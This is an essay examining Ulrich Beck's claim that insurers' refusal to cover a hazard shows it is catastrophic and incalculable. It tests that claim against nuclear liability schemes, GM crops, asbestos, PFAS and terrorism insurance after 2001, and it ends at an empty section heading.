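# Ulrich Beck on manufactured, uninsurable risk and the limits of insurance

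## What did Beck mean by manufactured risk, and where does insurance come in?

Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) was a German sociologist who held chairs at Münster, Bamberg and Munich and was a visiting professor at the London School of Economics from 1997. His best-known book, *Risikogesellschaft*, appeared in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. According to Rasborg's *Ulrich Beck* (2021), it has been translated into more than 25 languages. The title means "risk society", Beck's name for a society increasingly occupied with the hazards that its own industry, science and technology produce.

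Beck thought the gravest of these hazards could no longer be calculated or controlled, and he cited private insurers' refusal to cover them as one sign of this. Inferring the character of a hazard from insurers' refusal to cover it is called the insurance principle. Understanding this inference requires knowing what insurers ordinarily do.

### How insurance works

An insurer pools many people's risks. Suppose that 10,000 households each own a house worth €200,000, and that each house has a one-in-1,000 chance of burning down in a given year. No household knows whether its own house will burn, but the group can expect about ten fires a year, at a cost of €2 million. If each household pays €200, their payments cover the losses in an average year. That €200 is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size, and it forms the core of the premium. The insurer then adds charges for its running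 costs, its profit and the risk of a bad year.

Bad years matter less as the pool grows. If the fires are independent, the yearly count among 10,000 houses typically differs from the expected ten by about three, or roughly 30%. Among a million houses, it differs from the expected 1,000 by about 32, or 3%. This is the law of large numbers, and it explains the claim in the textbook chapter *The Insurance Solution and Institutions* that moving risks to insurers lowers the risk to society as a whole, as well as spreading it. Insurers hold reserves against the variation that remains. They also buy reinsurance, paying another company to take over part of their losses.

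The same formula can be applied to 400 nuclear reactors, again with invented numbers. If each has a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident that costs €100 billion, the premium is €10 million per reactor, which an operator could probably afford. But the whole pool then collects €4 billion a year, so one accident would use up 25 years of premiums, and it might happen in the first year. A separate problem arises if nobody can tell whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, because the insurer then has to guess at a premium between €1 million and €100 million.

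Insurers and governments deal with such cases in several ways. An insurer can add an exclusion, a clause that removes a stated kind of loss from a policy's cover. Insurers can also form an insurance pool to share a risk too large for any one of them. Lawmakers can set a liability cap, which limits what an operator must pay after an accident, however large the damage. Many countries cap the liability of their nuclear operators. A state can also provide a government backstop, a promise to pay losses above what private insurers cover.

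A hazard is incalculable if nobody can estimate its probability or possible damage well enough to set a price. It is uninsurable if private insurers will not cover it, or will cover only a small part of the possible loss. These are different problems, since the 400 reactors would be hard to insure even if everyone agreed on the odds.

### From fate to decisions

Beck's own argument starts with who is to blame for a disaster rather than with insurance. For most of history, people blamed famine, plague and earthquake on gods, demons or nature. They could pray or do good works, but they had nobody to sue. In *Living in the world risk society*, a public lecture at the London School of Economics, Beck (2006) said, "Risks presuppose human decisions." When a hazard follows from a decision, it raises the question of who made that decision and who must answer for it, even where the law almost never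 holds anyone responsible. Two years later in Seoul, in *World at Risk: The New Task of Critical Theory*, Beck (2008) defined "danger" as what nature causes and "risk" as what humans cause.

A manufactured risk is a hazard that arises from human decisions, especially technological ones. Beck's own terms changed over the years and included "new risks" and later "manufactured uncertainties". The British sociologist Anthony Giddens popularized the phrase "manufactured risk", using it for hazards that arise from advancing science and technology and have little precedent, in contrast to the "external" risks of nature.

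The definition by itself covers too much, because Columbus made a decision when he sailed, and so does anyone who lights a cigarette. In *Risk Society*, the English translation of his 1986 book, Beck (1992) grants that risks are not a modern invention, but replies that Columbus ran a personal risk, whereas nuclear fission and stored radioactive waste threaten everyone. The older hazards of towns and factories were also easier to notice. Sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century reportedly choked on its foul fumes before they could drown. People cannot sense radioactivity or traces of pesticide in food, so they depend on experts to learn that they are exposed.

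Mythen (2004), in *Ulrich Beck*, an earlier critical introduction to Beck's work, divides the history of hazards into three periods. Natural hazards dominate pre-industrial life. Industrial society adds more and more human-made ones, such as smoking, drinking and injuries at work. In the risk society, from about the 1970s, potentially catastrophic hazards from industry and science become prominent. As Mythen says, the historical support for this division is fairly thin. The middle period matters for the insurance argument because factory accidents already came from human decisions, and industrial society had found a way to live with them.

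### Money for damage

That way was insurance, in a broad sense that includes public welfare systems as well as private companies. Beck took this view from François Ewald, a French theorist of insurance. A crushed hand is a private misfortune for the worker, but across a whole industry such injuries happen with a known frequency, so a fund can pay for them at a known cost. Ewald argued that accident statistics, together with the exchange of money for damage, allowed states to promise security even though the future stayed open. Mythen quotes him as saying, "To calculate a risk is to master time, to discipline the future".

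Beck described the result as a kind of contract. Society accepts that industry will injure people, and in return industry and the state limit the injuries and pay for them. Nobody has to prove that each accident was someone's fault, because the system treats accidents as part of industrial production. In Beck's account, people tolerated accidents because they believed compensation could make good the harm.

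Beck thought risk calculations had never been as neutral as they looked. Insurance premiums are based on the probability of a harm times its extent, but he denied that risk is just this product, because somebody first has to decide what counts as harm and who has to prove it. Powerful people and firms are better placed to make those decisions. This criticism is about how the calculation is used, but he also made the stronger claim that it fails altogether for the new hazards.

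### Three ways the new hazards escape

In his 2006 lecture, Beck listed three features of global risks. He repeated the list in Seoul in 2008 and in Moscow in 2012, with small changes to the spelling and examples.

*De-localization* means that neither the causes nor the effects of a risk stay in one place. Beck distinguishes spatial, temporal and social forms. Spatially, climate change crosses borders, and Beck had already noted in his 1986 book that forests were dying in Norway and Sweden, which had hardly any heavily polluting industry of their own. Temporally, nuclear waste stays dangerous for so long that no one can say when its effects end, and the victims of a reactor accident include people born years later and far away. Socially, the chains of cause and effect grow so long that nobody can reliably assign a harm to a culprit. Beck's example is a 1985 report in which West Germany's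 council of environmental experts found significant concentrations of DDT and two other toxic substances in mothers' milk. The pesticides and herbicides that contained them were already off the market, and the council could not determine where the residues came from.

Each of these is awkward for an insurer. A policy normally has a term and a territory, and a claim needs someone who caused the loss. Pooling also works best when losses are independent, as house fires mostly are. A hazard that spreads across a continent hits many policyholders at once, which removes much of the benefit of a large pool.

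*Incalculableness* means that the consequences are "in principle incalculable". Beck rests this claim mainly on what people do not know that they do not know. The lecture's example is CFCs, the chemicals in old refrigerators. In 1974, about 45 years after their discovery, the chemists Rowland and Molina proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. An actuary in 1930 could have read every accident record without finding any reason to account for ozone damage in the premium. Beck also borrows here from two economists of the interwar years, Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, who separated measurable risk from uncertainty. For Knight, the difference was whether one could form a group of similar cases with a known spread of outcomes. An insurer of 10,000 houses can more or less do this, but an insurer of a brand-new technology cannot.

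I would want to know how far "in principle" extends, and Beck does not really say.

Nobody had thought of the hazard in the CFC case. A reactor accident is different because everyone knows it can happen, and engineers at least try to estimate the odds.

*Non-compensatibility* means that money cannot make up for the damage. If the climate has changed irreversibly, or terrorists already have weapons of mass destruction, then in Beck's words "it is too late". His Moscow lecture, *Living in and Coping with World Risk Society* (Beck 2012), came the year after Fukushima and replaces the terrorism example with the "Super-GAU", the German term for a reactor accident worse than the worst one its designers planned for.

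Ewald argued that when compensation no longer works, societies turn to precaution and try to prevent even harms that nobody has proven exist. He compared this attitude to Descartes's method of doubt. Just as Descartes imagined a demon bent on deceiving him, people should imagine, before acting, the worst that an innocent-looking enterprise could hide. Beck accepted this diagnosis but was uneasy about where it led. He warned that if every imaginable scenario counts, the line between reason and hysteria blurs. In the lecture, he cited the 2003 Iraq war as one fought at least partly to prevent something that nobody could know.

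Beck was describing expectations as much as physical facts. In the lecture, he presents the three features as part of how people perceive global risk, and says it is irrelevant whether the world is objectively safer than it used to be. Sørensen (2018), in *Ulrich Beck*, places him somewhere between realism, which treats risks as things in the world, and constructivism, which treats them as products of social definition. This makes an insurer's refusal to cover a risk harder to interpret, because it might be evidence about the hazard or only about what people at the insurance company believe.

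### Organized irresponsibility

Manufactured risks come from decisions, so someone ought to answer for them. But institutions produce these hazards together, and the causes are so tangled that no institution can be held to account, a situation Beck calls "organized irresponsibility."

The idea dates from *Gegengifte* (1988), which appeared in English as *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk*. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, Beck (2009) explains that it grew out of an argument with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Luhmann saw modern society as a set of separate systems that each handle problems in their own terms: the economy in prices, law in guilt, science in truth, politics in majorities. On his account, a hazard that fits none of these terms barely registers in any of the systems, and protesters who insist on it only make noise. Beck agreed with much of this description but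 drew the opposite conclusion, that the hazard is real, that the systems produce it jointly, and that none is held responsible because the labour is divided between them.

Someone injured by a pesticide, for example, would struggle to find a defendant, because everyone involved had a defined responsibility and may well have met it. The manufacturer sold a legal product, the regulator approved it on the evidence it had, toxicologists tested it under proper conditions of use, and the farmer followed the label or could not read it.

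### What the insurers' refusal adds

Beck's first statement about insurers, on page 22 of *Risk Society*, is very short. He argues that the ideas behind ordinary risk calculation, including "accident" and "insurance", do not fit the new threats, and gives the example that atomic plants "are not privately insured or insurable". He then moves on to accidents that outlast generations. At this stage, the missing insurance only illustrates a point that he makes on other grounds.

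Beck made the fuller claim in the article "From Industrial Society to the Risk Society", which appeared in English in 1992; a chapter with nearly the same title is in his *World Risk Society* (1999). In the article, he uses private insurers' refusal to provide cover as the criterion for separating calculable risks from uncontrollable threats, rather than just as an example. Under this insurance principle, he argues that society has crossed the boundary when insurers decline cover because the risk looks too large or too unpredictable.

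Later texts are less consistent. The three features in the 2006 lecture cover compensation but don't mention insurers. In Seoul, Beck said only that the traditional techniques of risk assessment, management and insurance were "no longer fully functional", which is much milder than "uninsurable". In *World Risk Society and Manufactured Uncertainties*, Beck (2009) again firmly separates manufactured uncertainties from risks that actuaries can price and insurers can back.

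The direction of the reasoning also changes. The 2009 article on critical theory calls the new threats "objectively uncontrollable and hence no longer insurable in their ultimate effects", so the lack of insurance follows from the lack of control. Sørensen summarizes the theory in the same order, with risks that are non-calculable and therefore uninsurable. The insurance principle reasons in the opposite direction, inferring from a lack of insurance that a hazard is incalculable. To make that inference, Beck must also assume that insurers would have offered cover if they had been able to calculate the risk. Critics challenged that assumption, and Beck later answered them.

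Still, Beck's attraction to the insurers is understandable, because critics of a technology usually have trouble getting its experts to listen. In their introduction to *Risk Society*, Scott Lash and Brian Wynne describe British farm workers who said that herbicides were making them ill. A government committee of mostly toxicologists consulted the laboratory literature and found no risk. When the workers returned with a thicker dossier of cases, the committee dismissed it as anecdotal.

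If an insurance company declines to insure a reactor that its builders call safe, its doubt is much harder to dismiss as a dislike of technology. The company belongs to the same commercial economy that the engineers are defending, and it employs people who calculate risks for a living. It makes money by selling cover, so it loses income when it turns down a customer. It also has to pay if it gets the odds wrong, which the engineer who vouches for the plant usually does not.

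Beck's argument depends on insurers having refused cover. On page 22 he names no insurer and cites no policy or figure, and he acknowledges in the preface that the book offers social theory "without any methodological safeguards".

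## Have private insurers refused to cover nuclear, genetic and chemical hazards?

Private insurers had been covering atomic plants for almost thirty years when Beck wrote in 1986 that the plants were not privately insured. They covered only a small part of the possible loss, so whether he was right depends on whether partial cover counts as insurance.

### Nuclear pools and the American scheme

Nuclear reactors were hard to insure from the start. Slides from a 2013 workshop of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency give the insurers' reasons: there are few plants to insure, accidents are rare but potentially catastrophic, and one event can bring claims under many policies at once. Insurers therefore excluded nuclear risks from their ordinary policies, and from the 1950s they formed national pools to cover the plants. According to *Liability and insurance of nuclear power plants*, a lecture announcement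 from the German nuclear society KTG, up to 300 insurers worldwide can share the risk of a single plant.

The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to get private companies to build reactors. Heal and Kunreuther (2010), in *Environment and Energy*, explain that insurers were reluctant to cover reactors because they did not know how likely a severe accident was or what it would cost. Congress responded with a liability cap and two layers of funds to pay claims up to that cap, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes.

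The first layer is private insurance, currently $500 million per site. Under the U.S. Code (2018), operators of large reactors must carry the maximum that private sources offer, so this figure shows roughly where the insurers stop. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million. That is 0.22% of the sum insured, as though the pool expected to pay out in full about once every 450 years per site. (The true expectation must be lower, since part of the premium goes on costs, profit and smaller claims.)

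Reactor owners, not insurance companies, fund the second layer. If damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a 5% surcharge. Together the two layers come to about $16.3 billion, of which private insurers would pay 3%. The owners pay their shares only after an accident and owe no more than $24.7 million per reactor per year, so victims might wait more than six years for the full amount. If damage exceeded the cap of about $16.3 billion, Congress would have to decide whether to pay more and where to find the money.

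No American accident has exceeded the first layer. The most expensive was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which cost the pools about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. They had $140 million of cover available, or roughly $600 million in today's money. Allowing for inflation, American insurers offer no more per site now than they did then, despite having had almost half a century to learn about the risk.

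### Germany and its neighbours

Other countries divide the loss differently. The figures below for Germany, Japan and France come from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026), and those for the United States come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Country | Limit on the operator's liability | Money the operator must have ready | Who pays above that |
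| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | About $16.3 billion | $500 million of insurance; reactor owners share the rest | Congress decides |
| Germany | None | €2.5 billion | The operator, with public and international funds |
| Japan | None | ¥120 billion | The operator, with any aid parliament approves |
| France | €700 million | €700 million | Public funds up to €1.2 billion, then €300 million of international funds |

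Before Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023, its nuclear liability scheme allowed operators to secure most of the required money without insurers. In 2011 the German insurance pool covered about €256 million per reactor, a tenth of the required sum. The operators' parent companies covered the rest through mutual guarantees.

That doesn't prove that insurers had refused to sell them more. The UK government's *Nuclear third party liability for advanced nuclear technologies* expects operators of power reactors to hold €1.2 billion of cover in 2027, and most of them obtain it through nuclear insurance. If British operators can buy that much, a French operator could probably buy more than €700 million, but the law doesn't require it to. In the American first layer, insurers set the limit themselves.

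### What Fukushima cost

The ¥120 billion of cover that Japan required fell far short of the compensation paid after the 2011 Fukushima accident. By late 2025 evacuees had received over ¥11 trillion, about ninety times that amount, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*. The association represents the nuclear industry and considers the payments generous, so it has little reason to exaggerate the shortfall.

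Private insurers did not pay even the first ¥120 billion, because the Japanese pool's liability policy excluded earthquakes and tsunamis. The state covered those risks under a separate agreement. In 2012 the pool declined to renew its cover for the wrecked plant, so the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had to deposit the required sum itself.

TEPCO's liability was in principle unlimited. But Eberl and Jus, in *Evaluating policies to attain the optimal exposure to nuclear risk*, report that its equity in 2011 was ¥2.6 trillion, less than a quarter of what the evacuees have since received. They also cite an early estimate that the whole accident would cost up to $250 billion. The government stepped in so that the company could survive and keep paying compensation.

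The American scheme would have covered more of Fukushima's damages, but not all of them. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for an accident involving three reactors at one site, as at Fukushima, would be capped at $47.8 billion. It compares this limit with media reports that Fukushima's damages to the public exceeded $90 billion.

### What would full cover cost?

A few weeks after the accident, Günther, Karau and colleagues (2011) published an estimate for Germany in *Calculating a risk-appropriate insurance premium to cover third-party liability risks*. They worked at Versicherungsforen Leipzig, an insurance consultancy that grew out of Leipzig University. The German Renewable Energy Federation, whose members compete with nuclear power, commissioned the work.

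They combined earlier studies of accident odds and damage with their own assumptions and calculated an average sum insured of €6,090 billion, more than twice Germany's annual economic output. Building up that sum over 100 years would require €19.5 billion a year from every plant and would add between €0.14 and €2.36 to the price of each kilowatt-hour.

The €19.5 billion matches what a plant would have to save each year, at 2% interest, to have €6,090 billion after a century. Unlike the €200 that each household paid for fire cover, this sum does not depend on how likely an accident is, once the savings period is fixed. The lower price per kilowatt-hour fits a single fund shared by all 17 German reactors, and the higher one fits 17 separate funds.

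Multiplying probability by loss gives a core premium far below €19.5 billion. For a €6,090 billion accident, the premium is €609 million if the yearly chance is one in 10,000, and €6 million if it is one in a million. The problem of an early accident remains, however. According to pv magazine's *True cost of nuclear examined in new study* (2011), the Leipzig team concluded that nuclear disasters are in practice not insurable, because the loss is so large and its probability is hard to estimate.

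Fifteen years later, the Swiss business federation economiesuisse commissioned its own study from Hato Schmeiser, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen. Economiesuisse's summary, *Study shows in figures for the first time* (2026), reports his finding that the theoretical premium for new reactors would be at most 0.00009 centimes per kilowatt-hour, or a few tens of thousands of francs a year for a whole Swiss fleet. If the damage were CHF 100 billion, a premium this low would imply less than one such accident in three million years. The federation concedes that the market might not offer cover for very large sums.

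Each study produced a figure that its sponsor could use. The Leipzig figure reflects how long it takes to build up an enormous reserve, and the Swiss one relies on engineers' estimates of very small probabilities. *The external costs of nucleair power*, by the Dutch consultancy CE Delft, puts the uninsured risk between the two, at several million euros per plant per year. Including people's aversion to disasters could make that estimate dozens of times higher.

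### Is the cap a subsidy?

Many economists regard a liability cap as a hidden subsidy. If an accident could cost $100 billion and the operator's liability is capped at $16 billion, someone else bears the risk of the remaining $84 billion without charging for it. Heal and Kunreuther, writing when the American cap was about $10 billion, guessed that the cap was perhaps a tenth of the cost of a meltdown that released radioactivity. They thought the government's expected liability was probably in the billions of dollars.

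The subsidy may also weaken operators' incentive to invest in safety. Suppose a new cooling system would reduce the chance of a $100 billion accident by one in 100,000 a year. The system would be worth $1 million a year to society, but only $160,000 to an operator whose losses stop at $16 billion. Eberl and Jus point out that bankruptcy has the same effect where the law sets no cap, as in Germany and Japan, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

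Supporters of Price-Anderson reply that it guarantees victims a source of money that ordinary lawsuits might not provide as quickly, or at all. This is a fair argument for the two layers of funding but a weaker one for the cap, because a country can require the same funding and leave liability above it unlimited, as Germany does.

Eberl and Jus propose charging the operator for the damage nobody insures. The operator would first issue catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn extra interest but lose their money if a specified accident happens. The regulator would use this extra interest to estimate each plant's risk, then charge the operator a matching fee for the damage the state would have to cover. If investors wanted an extra 0.1% a year, for example, the fee on €100 billion of uncovered damage would be €100 million a year. Investors also want extra interest for taking on a risk they poorly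 understand, so the fee would probably be too high unless the regulator corrected for this.

Switzerland already charges for a small part of its government backstop. In *Bundesprämie in der neuen KHV*, Schmeiser and Gatzert show how the state can price a layer of cover between CHF 1 billion and CHF 1.8 billion. If the chance of an accident were one in 500 a year, an illustrative figure, the operator would pay CHF 1.6 million. The state can calculate this premium because the layer has an upper limit.

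### Genetically modified crops

Insurers came closer to refusing outright with genetically modified (GM) crops, although the losses were mostly commercial. In 2003 the British campaign group FARM asked the country's main farm insurers, including NFU Mutual, whether they would cover growers of GM crops, and found that none would. FARM opposed the crops, but the insurers' answers are still evidence of what cover British farmers could buy.

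German insurers took a similar position a year later, when parliament made GM growers liable to neighbours whose harvests picked up GM material and lost value. If nobody could tell whose pollen had drifted, all the growers nearby could be liable. Pollen drifts every summer, and insurers generally avoid covering losses that are almost certain to happen. Denmark instead charged GM growers a fee per hectare and used the money to compensate their neighbours.

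The reinsurer Swiss Re had examined the subject in 1998, in a publication subtitled "the power of public perception". It considered both whether the crops were dangerous and how public attitudes might change what people and courts counted as damage. Later events supported this concern about public attitudes. In 2011 the chemical company Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to American rice farmers after traces of its unapproved GM rice turned up in the harvest and export markets closed, although nobody had shown that the rice harmed anyone.

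The law rarely forced insurers to decide whether to cover these hazards. Germany's Genetic Engineering Act of 1990 makes operators liable without proof of fault, with liability now capped at €85 million. It also provides for compulsory cover, but no government has issued the regulation needed to bring that requirement into effect.

GM crops could make one kind of insurance unobtainable while lowering premiums for insurance against poor harvests. From 2008 the US federal crop insurance programme, which private companies sell and the government backs, gave some farmers a discount for planting certain GM maize, because its yields were more reliable.

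### Pollution, asbestos and PFAS

Chemical pollution can be an ordinary insurable risk. Heal and Kunreuther give the example of leaking underground fuel tanks. Like house fires, the leaks are mostly independent of one another, and insurers have past data on them, which they largely lack for nuclear meltdowns.

For much of the twentieth century, American insurers covered pollution under general business liability policies. In the early 1970s they began to exclude it unless the release was "sudden and accidental", but some courts read "sudden" to mean unexpected and made insurers pay for years of slow leakage. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which made companies liable for cleaning up waste they had dumped legally decades earlier. Insurers had not anticipated such a law when they set their old premiums. By 1986 their standard policy excluded nearly all pollution.

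However, specialist insurers still sell separate pollution policies, usually after inspecting the site. These policies have a fixed limit and cover only claims made while the policy is in force, which protects insurers from claims made decades after a policy has expired.

Life insurers responded to the danger of asbestos long before liability insurers did. In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential, reported that American and Canadian life insurers generally declined asbestos workers because of conditions in the industry. Yet liability insurers went on covering asbestos manufacturers for more than half a century. The diseases often take decades to appear, so the policies looked profitable for a long time.

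Asbestos lawsuits multiplied in the 1970s, and courts applied policies that insurers had sold throughout the years of exposure. Insurers made asbestos exclusions standard in the mid-1980s, after the years of heaviest exposure. Asbestos and pollution claims helped bring the Lloyd's of London insurance market close to collapse in the early 1990s. By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims in the United States, costing companies and their insurers about $70 billion.

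Insurers have moved somewhat faster on PFAS, a group of thousands of long-lasting chemicals found in products such as non-stick coatings and firefighting foam. In 2023 the manufacturer 3M agreed to pay at least $10.3 billion to American public water systems over PFAS contamination. That same year, the company that drafts standard American policy wording introduced exclusions for the chemicals. Insurers and manufacturers are still disputing older policies in court, including whether a general pollution exclusion already rules out PFAS claims. Manufacturers had been selling PFAS since the middle of the twentieth century, so this specific exclusion also came decades after the hazard.

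Private insurers have refused cover outright less often than they have limited or withdrawn it. Nuclear insurers offered partial cover from the beginning, so Beck's remark about atomic plants is right only about the upper part of the loss. Farm insurers refused to cover particular losses from GM crops. Insurers sold broad cover for chemical hazards for decades and withdrew it once the claims arrived. Asbestos fits Beck's account worst, because manufacturers could buy liability insurance throughout the years when their workers were inhaling the fibres.

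## Does an insurer's refusal show that a risk is catastrophic and incalculable?

In January 2020, two Australian insurers, Suncorp and IAG, temporarily stopped selling policies in parts of Victoria and New South Wales hit by bushfires, one of several withdrawals cited in *Climate change and insurance* (Collier, Elliott and Lehtonen, 2021). Presumably they stopped because the people keenest to buy a policy that week already had fires nearby. Their decision does not show that house fires had become incalculable.

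The insurance principle needs insurers to refuse for particular reasons, and they have many others.

### Berliner's criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner published criteria for judging whether a risk is insurable. Researchers have since applied them to cyberattacks, terrorism, pandemics and climate change. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight criteria. The table phrases each one as a question and gives an example of a failure to meet it.

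| Criterion | What the insurer asks | A risk that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomness | Does the loss happen by chance? | Pollen that drifts onto a neighbour's field every summer |
| Maximum possible loss | Could we survive the worst case? | A reactor meltdown near a city |
| Average loss per event | Do we know what a typical loss costs? | Injuries from a chemical nobody has studied |
| Loss exposure | Do we know how often losses occur? | An accident that has never happened |
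| Information asymmetry | Does the buyer know much more than we do? | A fuel tank whose owner suspects a leak |
| Premium | Is there a price that both sides accept? | Cover that costs more than the buyer thinks it is worth |
| Cover limits | Is the most we can offer still useful to the buyer? | $1 million of cover for a $1 billion bridge |
| Public policy | Would society tolerate this cover? | Insurance against fines for deliberate dumping |

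Only the maximum possible loss bears directly on catastrophe, and only the average loss and the exposure concern what an insurer can estimate. A small, well-understood risk can fail any of the other criteria. For example, an insurer may know exactly how often fuel tanks leak and still turn down a particular owner.

### Size and ignorance

Suppose a plant could cause a loss of $200 billion, and everyone agrees the yearly chance is one in 10,000. The expected cost is $20 million a year, which a large operator could pay. But an insurer with $5 billion could not cover a $200 billion claim. It refuses because of the size of the loss, even though the risk is calculable.

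Forty such insurers could in theory promise the full sum by staking everything they own, but their investors would want to be paid for the risk. An extra 1% a year on $200 billion would come to $2 billion a year, a hundred times the expected loss. The operator might well decline cover at this price, and an outsider would then see an uninsured plant even though no insurer had refused.

Now suppose nobody knows the odds of the same accident, and the yearly chance could be anywhere from one in a million to one in 1,000. The expected cost then ranges from $200,000 to $200 million a year. An insurer that refuses to name a premium in this case does so because it doesn't know how likely the accident is.

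The size of the loss could still explain why this hazard is uninsured, so suppose the loss is only $200 million, which our insurer could pay 25 times over. The expected cost is now between $200 and $200,000 a year, and the insurer might ask for $250,000 to be safe. A buyer who believes the lower figure would decline. The hazard would then be incalculable and uninsured, but hardly catastrophic.

Beck says insurers decline a risk because it looks too large or too unpredictable, but he treats their refusal as a sign that it is both. The difference matters in practice because more capital helps with size, whereas ignorance calls for research and may be impossible to overcome. *Risk as zombie category* similarly argues that Beck's observations on uninsurability would have gained a lot from a theory of not knowing. Its title applies Beck's own phrase for outdated sociological concepts to his concept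 of risk.

A refusal is still some evidence that a hazard is catastrophic and incalculable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten hazards in 100 are of this kind and that insurers refuse nine of them. Suppose insurers also refuse 27 of the other 90, for the reasons in the table. Then a refusal raises the chance that a hazard is of this kind from 10% to 25%. The size of the increase depends on how often insurers refuse for other reasons, which Beck never estimated.

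### Does Beck misunderstand insurance?

In *Against Beck*, the philosophers Campbell and Currie (2006) call Beck's criticisms of risk analysis groundless and say his comments on the insurance industry show that he does not understand some of its basics. They also accuse him of distorting the use of probability and of wrongly equating risk with people's perception of it.

Six years later the risk researcher Terje Aven (2012) assessed their case in *On the critique of Beck's view on risk and risk analysis*. Campbell and Currie assume that risk is a function of probability and harm, and that it really exists, so that people can be wrong about it. Aven points out that these premises are common but open to challenge. Other researchers define risk differently. He concludes that the case against Beck is still strong but needs nuance, especially on the distinction between belief and truth. Reading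 some of Beck's theses generously, he finds more support for them than Campbell and Currie allow.

This dispute affects how to interpret a refusal. If the plant has a true accident rate, the insurer may have it wrong. If a probability instead expresses what someone knows, an insurer that knows little hasn't made a mistake about a true rate. The second view suits Beck better, but it doesn't justify the insurance principle, because the refusal reflects that insurer's ignorance, and an engineer or a rival insurer may know more.

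### Terrorism cover after 11 September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers refused to cover terrorism and then changed their minds. Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, studied how the American insurance industry and government dealt with the aftermath. They found that the system compensated the losses reasonably well, despite some trouble, and that insurers and government then rearranged markets so that terrorism cover continued in many settings. They see government as the ultimate manager of the risk, and say their findings challenge many of Beck's claims about catastrophe and insurability.

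*Governing Alongside the Specter of Risk Society* (Bougen, 2009) examines the congressional debates on terrorism insurance from 2001 to 2007. Before the September 11 attacks, insurers had routinely included terrorism in their policies at no charge. After the attacks, they faced about $40 billion in claims. Fifteen days after the attacks, an industry representative told Congress that it would "become impossible to provide our customers with terrorism coverages".

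This proved wrong after about a month in at least one case. New Orleans International Airport had been paying $321,000 a year for $300 million of cover against nearly all risks, including terrorism. After 20 September it received an offer that excluded war and terrorism. Soon afterwards, an insurer offered $50 million of terrorism cover for $450,000. A second offer for the same amount of cover was just over $300,000. In the third week of October, the airport could buy another $100 million for $573,000.

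The price had fallen from 0.9% of the sum insured to under 0.6%. If the premium covered only the expected loss, that would be a change from one total loss every 111 years to one every 175. Insurers had probably recovered from the shock and begun to compete, since it is hard to believe that anyone had learned enough about terrorists' plans in those weeks to justify the difference. Insurers also disagreed on the price. *Regulation* (2005), a Cato Institute magazine, reports that $150 million of cover was offered after the attacks for $6.9 million a year. That is 4.6% of the sum insured, about eight times the last New Orleans rate, although some targets are more exposed than others.

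All this happened without a government backstop. Congress created one in November 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which also required insurers to offer terrorism cover to their customers who asked for it. Congress meant the act to last three years but extended it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, most recently to the end of 2027.

Bougen attributes the original act to lobbying more than to any proof that terrorism was uninsurable. Insurers and property owners wanted the backstop, and lawmakers heard about the insurance troubles of Disney World and Las Vegas casinos. One lawmaker worried that the industry "might be taking advantage of us". In October 2001 an insurance representative submitted written testimony that terrorism was not quantifiable and therefore not insurable within the industry's finite resources, but at the hearing the same person said that it was not quantifiable "at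 this stage".

An insurance industry that is asking the state to cover part of its losses can benefit from calling a risk uninsurable. This weakens one of the best reasons for trusting insurers, which is that they lose income whenever they turn a customer away.

Insurers did find ways to set prices. The Insurance Services Office, an advisory body whose rates many insurers followed, divided the country into three zones. For a $10 million building with $5 million of contents, the terrorism charge in 2005 was $300 in most places and $6,200 in five medium-risk cities. In New York, San Francisco, Washington and Chicago, it was $50,000 and would have risen to an estimated $71,500 without the backstop. These figures come from the insurance director of the Consumer Federation of America, who opposed renewing the act, and lawmakers did not dispute them.

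But a price doesn't prove that anyone has calculated the risk. In 2005 an industry witness told Congress, "a lot of what we are doing here on terrorism really is guesswork". I think this is a more serious problem for the insurance principle than the quick return of cover. Beck assumed that insurers would cover whatever they could calculate and refuse whatever they could not, yet they were selling terrorism policies that relied heavily on guesswork. Treating those policies as proof that terrorism is calculable repeats Beck's mistake of inferring whether a risk is calculable from whether insurers will cover it.

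Customers' choices also affect what insurers cover. Bougen's *The 'Becoming' Insurable of Terrorism Risk in the US* recounts an Alabama congressman saying that farmers in his district did not think their chicken houses needed terrorism insurance. Free public support can also push out private cover. The US Treasury concluded in 2005 that the federal backstop for terrorism insurance was likely to hold back private insurers' innovation and capacity. The Consumer Federation's witness, who had once run a federal reinsurance programme for riot damage, said that private reinsurers entered that market because the government charged a proper price for its cover.

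Beck's principle fits the most extreme risks better. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office examined cover for attacks with nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Most policies had excluded such attacks for years, and the office thought any purely market-driven expansion of cover "highly unlikely in the foreseeable future". One participant at a hearing said a hydrogen bomb in New York would cost trillions of dollars. The potential losses are huge and insurers know too little about the risk, and nobody seems to have found a price that overcomes both problems.

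Although terrorism cover returned, Ericson and Doyle describe a fragile system in which insurers' own judgements about uncertainty, along with the prospect of windfall profits and ruinous losses, create shortages of cover that produce new forms of inequality and exclusion. Insurers therefore add to insecurity as well as protecting people from it. A building owner who loses cover after an attack may also lose a bank loan, even if the building is no more likely to burn than it was the month before.

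### Catastrophe bonds and the climate

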